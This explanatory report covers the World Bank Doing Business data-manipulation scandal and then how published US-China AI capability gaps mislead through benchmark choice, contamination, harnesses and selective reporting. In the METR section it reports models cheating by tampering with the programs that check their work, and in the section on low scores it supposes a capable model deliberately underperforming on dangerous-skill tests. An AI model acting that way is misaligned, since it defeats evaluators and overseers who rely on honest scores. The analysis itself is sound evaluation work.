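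In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the ranks from 2006 to 2018 with a fixed method and a fixed set of countries. They concluded that Chile's swings came almost entirely from changes in method, while its laws hardly changed. They doubted that anybody had plotted against Bachelet, but they objected that the staff could see which countries would gain or lose as they revised the method. A reply, also published by the Center for Global Development, defended the revisions on the grounds that the 2013 panel had asked for broader indicators and the bank had consulted widely before adopting them.

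Romer soon wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation, and he resigned on 24 January. Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had already written to Chile's finance minister to defend the rankings. The World Bank (2018) said in a statement, "Objective data is not subject to political influence."

The bank then hired two finance researchers to audit the indicators. In *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) traced the figures for Chile and 12 other economies back to the original questionnaires and found no tampering, but they criticised the frequent changes of method, which made ranks from different years hard to compare. In July the World Bank (2018) announced that the audit proved the allegations "entirely unfounded and without merit".

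The auditors checked only the 2015 to 2017 editions. The 2018 edition, which contained altered data for China, had come out more than seven months before they finished.

### China's place in the 2018 edition

In January 2021 the bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They could not recover anything from staff phones, because the bank wipes them when employees leave or change devices.

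From mid-2017 to April 2018 the bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member governments. China was expected to play a key role and was worried about how the bank would recalculate each country's ownership share. From May 2017 Chinese officials also complained to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and others that China's 78th place in the ranking did not reflect its reforms. Machen and colleagues do not accuse those officials of anything improper, since governments often raised such concerns.

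The events of October 2017 took less than three weeks:

1. On 11 October the final ranking put China in 85th place. China's own score had improved, but the countries around it had improved more. On 16 October the team cleared the report for printing.
2. On 17 October aides to Kim asked the team how China's rank might rise, and told it to add data from Hong Kong, which ranked fifth in its own right. That would have put China in 70th place.
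3. On 18 October Georgieva took over the matter and ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. One of the team's managers suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai.
4. On 19 October the head of the research department told her that this would also raise other countries in China's part of the table. He proposed publishing the real numbers with an explanation. Instead, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was then advising Georgieva, worked with the team's managers to find individual entries to change.
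5. They changed three, on starting a business, borrowers' and lenders' legal rights, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, which brought it back to 78th. "Excellent work", Djankov wrote, and told them to publish.
6. The report appeared on 31 October.

The managers looked for entries that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. The team had initially withheld some points for a Chinese law on loans secured by collateral. Experts disagreed about what the law achieved, and no other country had the same law, so the managers could award more points without changing any other country's score. Changing the method would have affected many countries and required a public explanation.

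Each altered entry might have survived scrutiny on its own. The evidence of misreporting is that the managers first decided what rank they wanted and then searched for data that would produce it. When the bank reversed the changes in December 2020, China's score fell to 64.5 and its rank to 85th, according to a passage from the review that the Indian newspaper Udayavani quotes.

#### Who asked for the changes

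Machen and colleagues found that Kim's aides pushed for a change of method, presumably on his behalf, though there is no proof that he ordered one. Kim told the lawyers that his staff may have misread his wish to be kept informed. The lawyers also concluded that Georgieva and Djankov pressed for changes to specific entries.

The case against Djankov is stronger than the case against Georgieva. He denied any role and said he had been in London for most of that period, but his email and the bank's door records contradict him. Georgieva denied asking him to get involved, and the claim that she did rests on what colleagues told the lawyers. But emails show that she knew staff were considering other ways to calculate China's score. When the head of research wrote that he could "live with" the "technical solution", she told him to "wrap this up". He said she later thanked him for doing his "bit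 for multilateralism". She also drove to a manager's home on the weekend before publication to collect a printed copy of the report, and could not recall why.

### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

In 2019 the pressure came from a less senior official. That August, a draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then ran the department that produced the report, told the team to move Jordan down because a country in economic and social trouble would not be a credible winner. An employee went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

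Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice on matters the ranking covered, and in January 2019 Djankov had publicly predicted that the country would do well. He said two senior officials responsible for the Middle East had prompted the change. Both denied it.

Djankov wanted a lower score for Azerbaijan. He suspected that its government had influenced the experts who filled in the questionnaires. The team rechecked the data and confirmed most of the reforms, but he overruled the team and had three reforms left out. He also brought forward a change to how shareholder protection was scored after learning that it would hurt Azerbaijan. He maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate.

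| Country (edition) | What staff altered | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (2018) | Three entries made more favourable | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia (2020) | One more point for legal rights, less time for value-added tax | Most improved country | Not the most improved |
| United Arab Emirates (2020) | Less time for value-added tax, to match Saudi Arabia | 16th | 16th |
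| Azerbaijan (2020) | Reforms in three areas not counted | Outside the ten most improved | Among the ten, and six places higher |

Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports the corrections to the list of most improved countries, and Azernews' *World Bank* reports the six-place change in Azerbaijan's ranking.

### Why the controls failed

The bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team for *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (World Bank, 2020). Nine said managers had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it.

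Each year the team circulated a draft of the data throughout the bank for comment. In the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, it made 112 changes after that stage, none with documented approval from the department's management. Nine, the same ones staff later reported as irregular, also lacked a proper written reason. Five of those nine had passed all three levels of the team's own review, in which colleagues could not stop changes that their superiors had ordered.

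Much of the method was also unwritten. Staff told WilmerHale that the late change to shareholder protection broke the bank's policy, but nobody could produce a rule against it. Djankov defended his treatment of Azerbaijan by citing an "Uzbekistan Protocol", under which the team could hold back suspect reforms. Other members of the team said they knew of no established principle of that kind.

The people who compiled the ranking worked for managers who needed something from the ranked countries, which in 2017 was capital. In the Saudi case, staff suspected that revenue from advisory contracts mattered, but the evaluators estimated that the bank's paid advisory work linked to Doing Business was worth only about $20 million over 11 years. Keeping an important client satisfied seems a likelier motive than the fees. Country officials told the evaluators that they saw no conflict of interest, but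 many of the bank's staff did.

Nearly everyone who had worked under Djankov described a climate of fear. He told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Some employees were on short contracts and would have lost the right to live in the United States along with their jobs. Eight employees reported the changes only in June 2020, after he had left.

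Outsiders had little chance of finding them. Sandefur and Wadhwa could detect changes of method because the bank published the scores, but it kept its exchanges with the experts confidential, so nobody outside could compare an entry with the original answers. Morck and Shou had that access but looked at the wrong years. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer argues that the findings vindicate his warning that rankings were easy to manipulate. The findings do support that warning, but they concern different countries and a different method from the one he complained about.

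The World Bank (2020) admitted the irregularities on 27 August 2020 and paused the report. It corrected the data in December and discontinued Doing Business in September 2021.

### Georgieva's denial and the IMF's decision

By then Georgieva was managing director of the IMF, which had censured Argentina for inaccurate data eight years earlier. She said in a statement from the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" of the investigation as they related to her.

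The IMF's executive board, whose 24 members represent the fund's member countries, questioned Georgieva and WilmerHale. US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Georgieva that a thorough and fair review was essential (U.S. Treasury, *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with IMF Managing Director*, 2021). In October the board found that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (text on BM.ge, a Georgian business site).

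The board considered whether the evidence against one person was conclusive, and much of that evidence was testimony that she disputed. It did not find that WilmerHale was wrong, and its decision did not affect the corrections to China's data.

### Business Ready

The bank published the first edition of Business Ready, its replacement for Doing Business, in October 2024. That edition covered 50 economies, and the 2025 edition covered about twice as many. Business Ready scores ten topics, from setting up a company to insolvency, and groups the results under three headings: the quality of regulation, the public services that help firms comply, and how efficiently both work in practice. Its data come from expert questionnaires and surveys of firms.

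| Failure in Doing Business | What the bank does now | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Managers adjusted the method when they knew the ranks | Publishes a handbook with the questions and scoring rules | The bank still writes the rules |
| Staff altered single entries | Publishes detailed data and tools for recalculating the scores | An altered entry also recalculates correctly |
| Governments pursued one overall rank | Gives separate scores and no overall rank | Anyone can average the scores and rank countries |
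| Scores matched firms' experience poorly | Surveys firms as well as experts | Surveys have sampling errors |

Recalculating China's score with the published formula would have exposed an attempt to add Hong Kong, because that would have changed the formula, but it would have missed the three altered entries, which produced the published rank of 78th. To catch those, someone outside the team has to compare the entries with the experts' answers. WilmerHale recommended routine independent audits for this reason, and the internal auditors' report committed the bank to recirculating any late changes at least two weeks before publication.

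Trade unions have criticised how Business Ready scores labour rules, an objection critics also made to Doing Business. Dropping the overall rank also has a drawback. Morck and Shou had argued that ranks get more attention from politicians and journalists than subtler measures do, and that this attention pushed governments to reform.

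## How published AI capability figures can mislead

On 9 October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese AI models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap might reach nine months. These claims do not necessarily contradict each other, because they rest on different tests and measure the gap in different units, points and time.

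Unlike GDP, the AI gap is not an official statistic. Companies, universities and non-profit groups calculate it, and journalists and officials then quote it.

### Four choices behind every gap

1. Which models stand for each country. Analysts usually take the best model that a country's developers have released by a certain date.
2. Which benchmark to use, or which index that combines several benchmarks.
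3. Who runs the test, and how. The developer or an outsider may run it, and either can vary the harness, the number of attempts and how long the model may work.
4. How to express the difference. It can be a number of points, a percentage or a number of months.

### Gaps in per cent

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, put the American lead over China at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from China's ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

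The percentage means very little, because a chess-style rating has no natural zero. Only the difference *d* between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, it gives the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 39-point gap, the chance that a voter will prefer the American model is about 56 per cent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464 points and the gap would be 8.4 per cent instead of 2.7 per cent, but voters would prefer the American model as often as before. The percentage also depends on which rating is the denominator. Stanford HAI gives the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in its summary and 3.4 per cent in its main text, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by different ratings.

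Press accounts then compared the figure with older ones of a different kind. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in May 2023. The older figures are differences in test scores, so subtracting 2.7 from them does not show how much the gap narrowed.

China Daily's 3 per cent comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, and is based on a different test. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, V4.1 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The 2.3-point gap is 2.8 per cent of the higher score. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the Bloomberg report, cautioned that such rankings shift.

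*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Chinese models probably did improve faster on LiveBench, but a gap in per cent also tends to shrink as scores approach the maximum. Suppose the weaker of two models always fails twice as many tasks as the stronger one. If they score 20 and 60 out of 100, the weaker model is 67 per cent behind. If both then improve to 96 and 98, the gap is only 2 per cent.

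The LiveBench scores can be read the same way. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14 per cent more. That makes Anthropic's lead sound much bigger than 3 per cent, though both percentages come from the same two scores.

An easy test can completely hide a gap in capability between models. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most scored 100 per cent for how well the site worked. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the cost of the job still ranged from about $4 to $49.

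### Gaps in months

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, has found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and assumes that a single number, a model's general capability *θ*, can largely predict its score on each of them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

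Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all these values together, choosing those that best fit the scores it has collected. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 150 and 155 would score 50 and 73 per cent, but models with capabilities of 170 and 175 would score 98 and 99 per cent. A benchmark therefore gives useful information only about models whose capability is near its difficulty, and the method accounts for this. The scale has no upper limit, and Epoch set it so that GPT-5, which the American developer OpenAI released in August 2025, has a capability of 150.

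Epoch then converts the gap from points to months. For each day, it finds the last date when the best American model scored the same as or lower than the best Chinese model does on that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

In Epoch's published table of scores, which runs to December 2025, Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, has 146.8, more than a point higher. That put Alibaba's model about eight months behind on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, Epoch would have treated it as equal to o3, and the gap would probably have been about five months, counted from an American model released in July. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so a half-point difference is well within it.

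Gaps in points and in months can also move in different directions. Suppose the best American and Chinese models both have 150 points, and an American company releases one with 155. The gap in points jumps from zero to five, while the gap in months starts at zero and grows by a day each day. If a Chinese company then releases a model with 153 points, the gap in points falls to two. The gap in months keeps growing, because the Americans first passed 153 points on the day they reached 155.

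### Why estimates of the same gap differ

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), measured Kimi K3's lag in two ways.

The first estimate used the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3 came third, below Anthropic's Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and above its Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old. American developers had therefore reached Kimi K3's level 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 fell between two older OpenAI models, which put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

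Much of the difference comes from what the indexes contain. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are strongest in programming. The Epoch index gives mathematics more influence, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The commentator regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's as a measure of general ability. Epoch's index seems better for judging national capability, though a buyer choosing a programming assistant might prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

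The Epoch figure for Kimi K3, 155.5 points, was also less reliable than it looks. The commentator calculated it from Epoch's early results and some of Moonshot's own. An earlier statistical conversion from the Artificial Analysis score had given 158.3.

Both methods look backwards. To estimate how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American model, scaling01 extended the trend in Epoch scores and forecast that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That lag of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking figure, but it is a forecast, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is itself uncertain.

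The date of a reading matters as much as the choice of index. In the week after Kimi K3 came out, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. In late November, Ahmed gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points, or 28 per cent of the higher score. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so the new scores cannot show how much the gap has grown since July.

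| Gap | Models compared | Test or index | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | Best American and Chinese | Arena ratings | March 2026 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 months | Kimi K3 and earlier American models | Artificial Analysis | July 2026 |
| 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and earlier American models | Epoch index, calculated by scaling01 | July 2026 |
| About 3% | Best American and Chinese | LiveBench | September 2026 |
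| 18 points | Best American and Chinese | Artificial Analysis, new method | November 2026 |
| 7 months on average | Best American and Chinese | Epoch index | 2023 to 2025 |

Most recent estimates that measure the gap in months put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk relies mainly on Epoch, and Ahmed's figure of six to seven months is Epoch's too. Ahmed also cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. The evidence best supports a gap of around half a year in general ability and a smaller one in programming.

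Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. The article cites no test or index for his estimate, so readers cannot check it as they can check Epoch's.

#### Open and closed models

Another common figure, "four months behind," compares types of model, not countries. Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters their developers keep private, by an average of four months, or 8 index points. In an earlier edition of the comparison, the gap was three months and about 7 points.

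Readers can easily mistake the gap between open-weight and closed models for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But OpenAI has published an open-weight model, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. On Arena in March 2026, the best open-weight model was 49 points behind the leader, while the best Chinese model, which was closed, was 39 points behind.

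The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

All these gaps are meaningful only if scores reflect ability. They may not if a model's training data include the test questions, a problem called contamination. The model can then reproduce an answer it has seen instead of working it out, much as the pupils in Texarkana could. Contamination can be accidental, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether a developer trained on the test accidentally or deliberately.

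Some test questions have the wrong answer in the key, and some programming tasks come with checks that reject good solutions. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely quoted sets of programming problems, found both faults between them. These errors are honest, but they still affect comparisons between models. A model that solves a faulty task correctly may get no credit, while one that has memorised the expected answer does.

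Stanford HAI reports that reviewers found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2 per cent to 42 per cent. The highest rate was for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure may be misleading, because the axis of the accompanying chart has the label "Precision@50", which normally means the share of correct hits among the 50 items that a method ranks highest. If it means that here, reviewers found 21 of the 50 most suspicious questions to be invalid, and the share of invalid questions in the whole test could be far lower.

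### Publishing the best of many attempts

In 2025 critics accused Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model to rank higher on the Arena leaderboard, and of possibly training on test questions. Meta disputed the claims. One variant's ranking is poor evidence of how well another performs, so people who download a model may get a weaker version than the one that was ranked.

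*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which Stanford HAI summarises, argues that Arena rankings become hard to compare if developers can test variants privately and replace them outside the public record. It also shows that a developer with more Arena data can improve its models' results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

Private testing raises scores even if the variants are equally good. If chance typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down, the highest rating among ten variants will be about 15 points too high on average. In March 2026, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies on Arena, and the gap between the United States and China was 39 points.

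This distortion requires someone to choose which results to publish, so it is more likely than contamination to be intentional. But testing several variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development. It becomes misleading when the developer does not disclose how many variants it tried, or when the published score comes from a different variant than the one it releases.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish. Moonshot reported 35 results for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 results cover image understanding or agents, and none cover long documents, cyber security or biology. Moonshot did publish the results on which Kimi K3 lost to Fable 5, but a reader who counted only the wins over Opus 4.8 would still get a flattering picture of the model.

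### Changing the harness

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

Both scores are accurate. A harness that helps a model keep track of a long task may better show what the model can do in a finished product, while using the same harness for every model is fairer for comparing developers or countries. The comparison misleads when one country's model runs in a harness built for it and another country's model runs in a standard one. The 37-point gap between harnesses here is larger than most published gaps between countries.

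Many published scores come with less information than ARC Prize gave. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and that unusual ways of prompting them make comparisons unreliable. Outside testers have also found that some models scored lower than their developers had reported. Some developers may choose favourable settings on purpose, but a difference in settings alone does not show this.

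### Counting attempts in which the model cheated

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figures were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated.

A model cheats when it satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. Testers can count such an attempt as a failure because the task remains undone, which lowers the capability estimate, or as a success because it met the scoring rule, which raises the estimate. They can also leave it out, but then the estimate depends on the remaining attempts, which may not be typical.

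The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to scaling01, time horizons for programming double about every four months. A factor of 24 is between four and five doublings, so this one scoring decision changes the result by as much as roughly 18 months of progress would, which is more than Epoch's largest gap between the two countries. METR produced this range without misleading anyone. Publishing only one of the figures, as most summaries of a capability gap do, would have been more misleading.

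### Scores that are too low

Epoch dates models by public release, but developers often have them earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that Anthropic employees had had access to a model of that name since 24 February. Fable 5, released to the public in June, has an almost identical Epoch score. Going by those dates, Anthropic had this capability about three and a half months before the public could use it, unless it improved the model after February.

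If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones, release dates understate the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that they do, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch's figure. Outsiders cannot verify this adjustment because they can't test unreleased models. A Chinese developer or a government laboratory could also have an unreleased model.

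Released models can also score below their ability. Testers have limited money and time, and most benchmarks do not try to get a model's best possible performance. Safety training may lower a model's score by making it refuse tasks it could do. A developer could also train a model to do badly on particular tests, such as those for dangerous skills, and a capable enough model might do so without anyone asking it to. Either would be hard to detect from the scores, because deliberate failure and inability produce the same result.

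If a model did not cheat or memorise the answers, a high score is stronger evidence about its capability than a low one, because a success shows that the model could do the task at least once, while a failure may be due to the tester's budget, the harness or the model's training.

### Who gains from a larger or smaller gap

The size of the gap affects policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that democracies could slow their AI development only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the passage and says nobody she asked in Washington could say how big a lead would be enough. If policymakers accept Amodei's rule, a seven-month lead leaves some room to slow down, while a lead of a few weeks leaves almost none.

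People can use similar estimates of the US lead over China in AI to argue for opposite policies. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because Chinese developers depend on copying American advances and would have less to copy. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

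Governments could therefore have reasons to prefer either answer.

| | Reasons to look stronger | Reasons to look weaker |
|---|---|---|
| China | Win foreign customers and prestige, and suggest that American export controls have failed | Avoid tighter export controls and bans on Chinese models |
| United States | Reassure allies and investors, and show that export controls work | Justify subsidies, lighter regulation or stricter controls on China |

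China's incentives conflict. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek's result raised questions about the usefulness of American chip controls, which suits Beijing. But according to El Financiero, the success of Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the Trump administration would ban Chinese models. A gap of 3 per cent could therefore help China get the controls lifted but hurt its sales of models abroad.

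Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of about a trillion dollars, and investors will pay more for a clear lead. But American AI companies have also cited Chinese competition as a reason to press ahead, and that argument is more persuasive if the lead is small. Newspapers may also have an interest in how the lead is reported. The Chinese state owns China Daily, and Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed its ownership in Chow's article about the shrinking lead.

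Qian argues that impressions of China's progress depend less on capability scores than on other claims, many of them wrong or irrelevant, so these impressions can mislead even if nobody falsifies a number. People treat Chinese policy documents as if the government had already achieved what it announced. They also cite China's huge electricity supply, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it and electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

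None of the disputes described here has shown that a government falsified an AI capability figure. The documented problems are honest errors in tests, choices by testers and disputed conduct by companies. Organisations outside government publish the main figures. Some governments now test models themselves, but the gaps between countries that politicians quote come mostly from private indexes.

A government could make its country look weaker without falsifying any scores by asking its AI developers to keep their best models private. The indexes would then accurately record the older models. Such withholding would be harder to notice than a missing unemployment rate, because outsiders expect unemployment figures every month but have no fixed date on which to expect a new model.

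## Independent checks on national AI capability

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can check a Chinese developer's scores without its permission. Eurostat could not check the Greek accounts without permission. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a country's developers have, or look at who uses their models. These methods are cruder than testing a model, but they may give some warning of unreleased models.

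### Repeat tests by government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

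The two sides agree on what the model scores on a given test. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The six-month difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests (average) | 98% | 94% | 96% |
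| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2, neither of which is public, but was slightly ahead on the mathematics contests. Leaked questions could explain that pattern, because a model cannot memorise a test it has never seen. But the model did almost as badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a university's online training platform. The mathematics contests also separate the models poorly, since all of them score above 90 per cent. Leaked questions may have contributed to the gap, but the difficulty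 and type of the tasks probably also matter.

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a simpler version of Epoch AI's formula, in which the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent.

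CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But the size of the gap also depends on the weights. CAISI counts each of the five fields equally, and in this set of nine benchmarks, hacking and abstract reasoning have one each. If only these nine counted, the three on which DeepSeek did worst would have half of the total weight. Counting each benchmark equally would also be reasonable, and it would give those three a third of the weight and probably make the gap smaller.

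#### The British results on hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Both open-weight models UK AISI tested were Chinese.

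It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institute estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model tried the attack ten times.

| Model | Short tasks | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 4 months behind | Nearly 7 months behind |
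| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months behind | More than 7 months behind |

DeepSeek's result on the network attack falls just outside the headline range of four to seven months. Its model did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model even when it came out. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

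The institute says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking. It found DeepSeek's model level with Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, whereas CAISI found the model well behind Opus 4.6 and level with one of OpenAI's smaller models. Both findings may be right, as the institutes used different tasks and gave the models different budgets.

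#### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings a week after the company announced the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

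The institutes also asked the models to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they choose on the target. The best American models wrote exploits of this kind for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 wrote none.

On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. The two results do not conflict, because hacking makes up little of what that index measures, but a minister who read only one would get a very different picture depending on which it was. The joint assessment was also preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from the V8 tasks alone. They did not convert the result into months.

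They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so that a refusal would not count as a lack of ability. Most outside testers cannot do this because the developer controls a closed model's safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Whether a rival government's test is independent

CAISI's tests are independent checks in the sense of this report because neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government controls them. But the American government has an interest in the results, so the tests may not meet the third condition for a useful check, that nobody gains a reward from its value.

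When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the agency's tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China and can cite a large gap as evidence that its restrictions work.

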